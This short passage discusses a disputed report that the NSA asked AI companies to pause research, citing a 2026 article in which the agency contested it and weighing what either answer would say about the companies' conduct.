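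It remains in dispute whether the NSA asked for a pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency contested the reports of a request on 8 December. If it did ask, a company that carried on put its own judgement above the government's, and one that stopped gave up valuable research for safety. If it did not, companies had no request to follow or refuse. Outsiders would need to see the request, or a record showing that there was none, before treating the episode as evidence of how any of the parties behaves.
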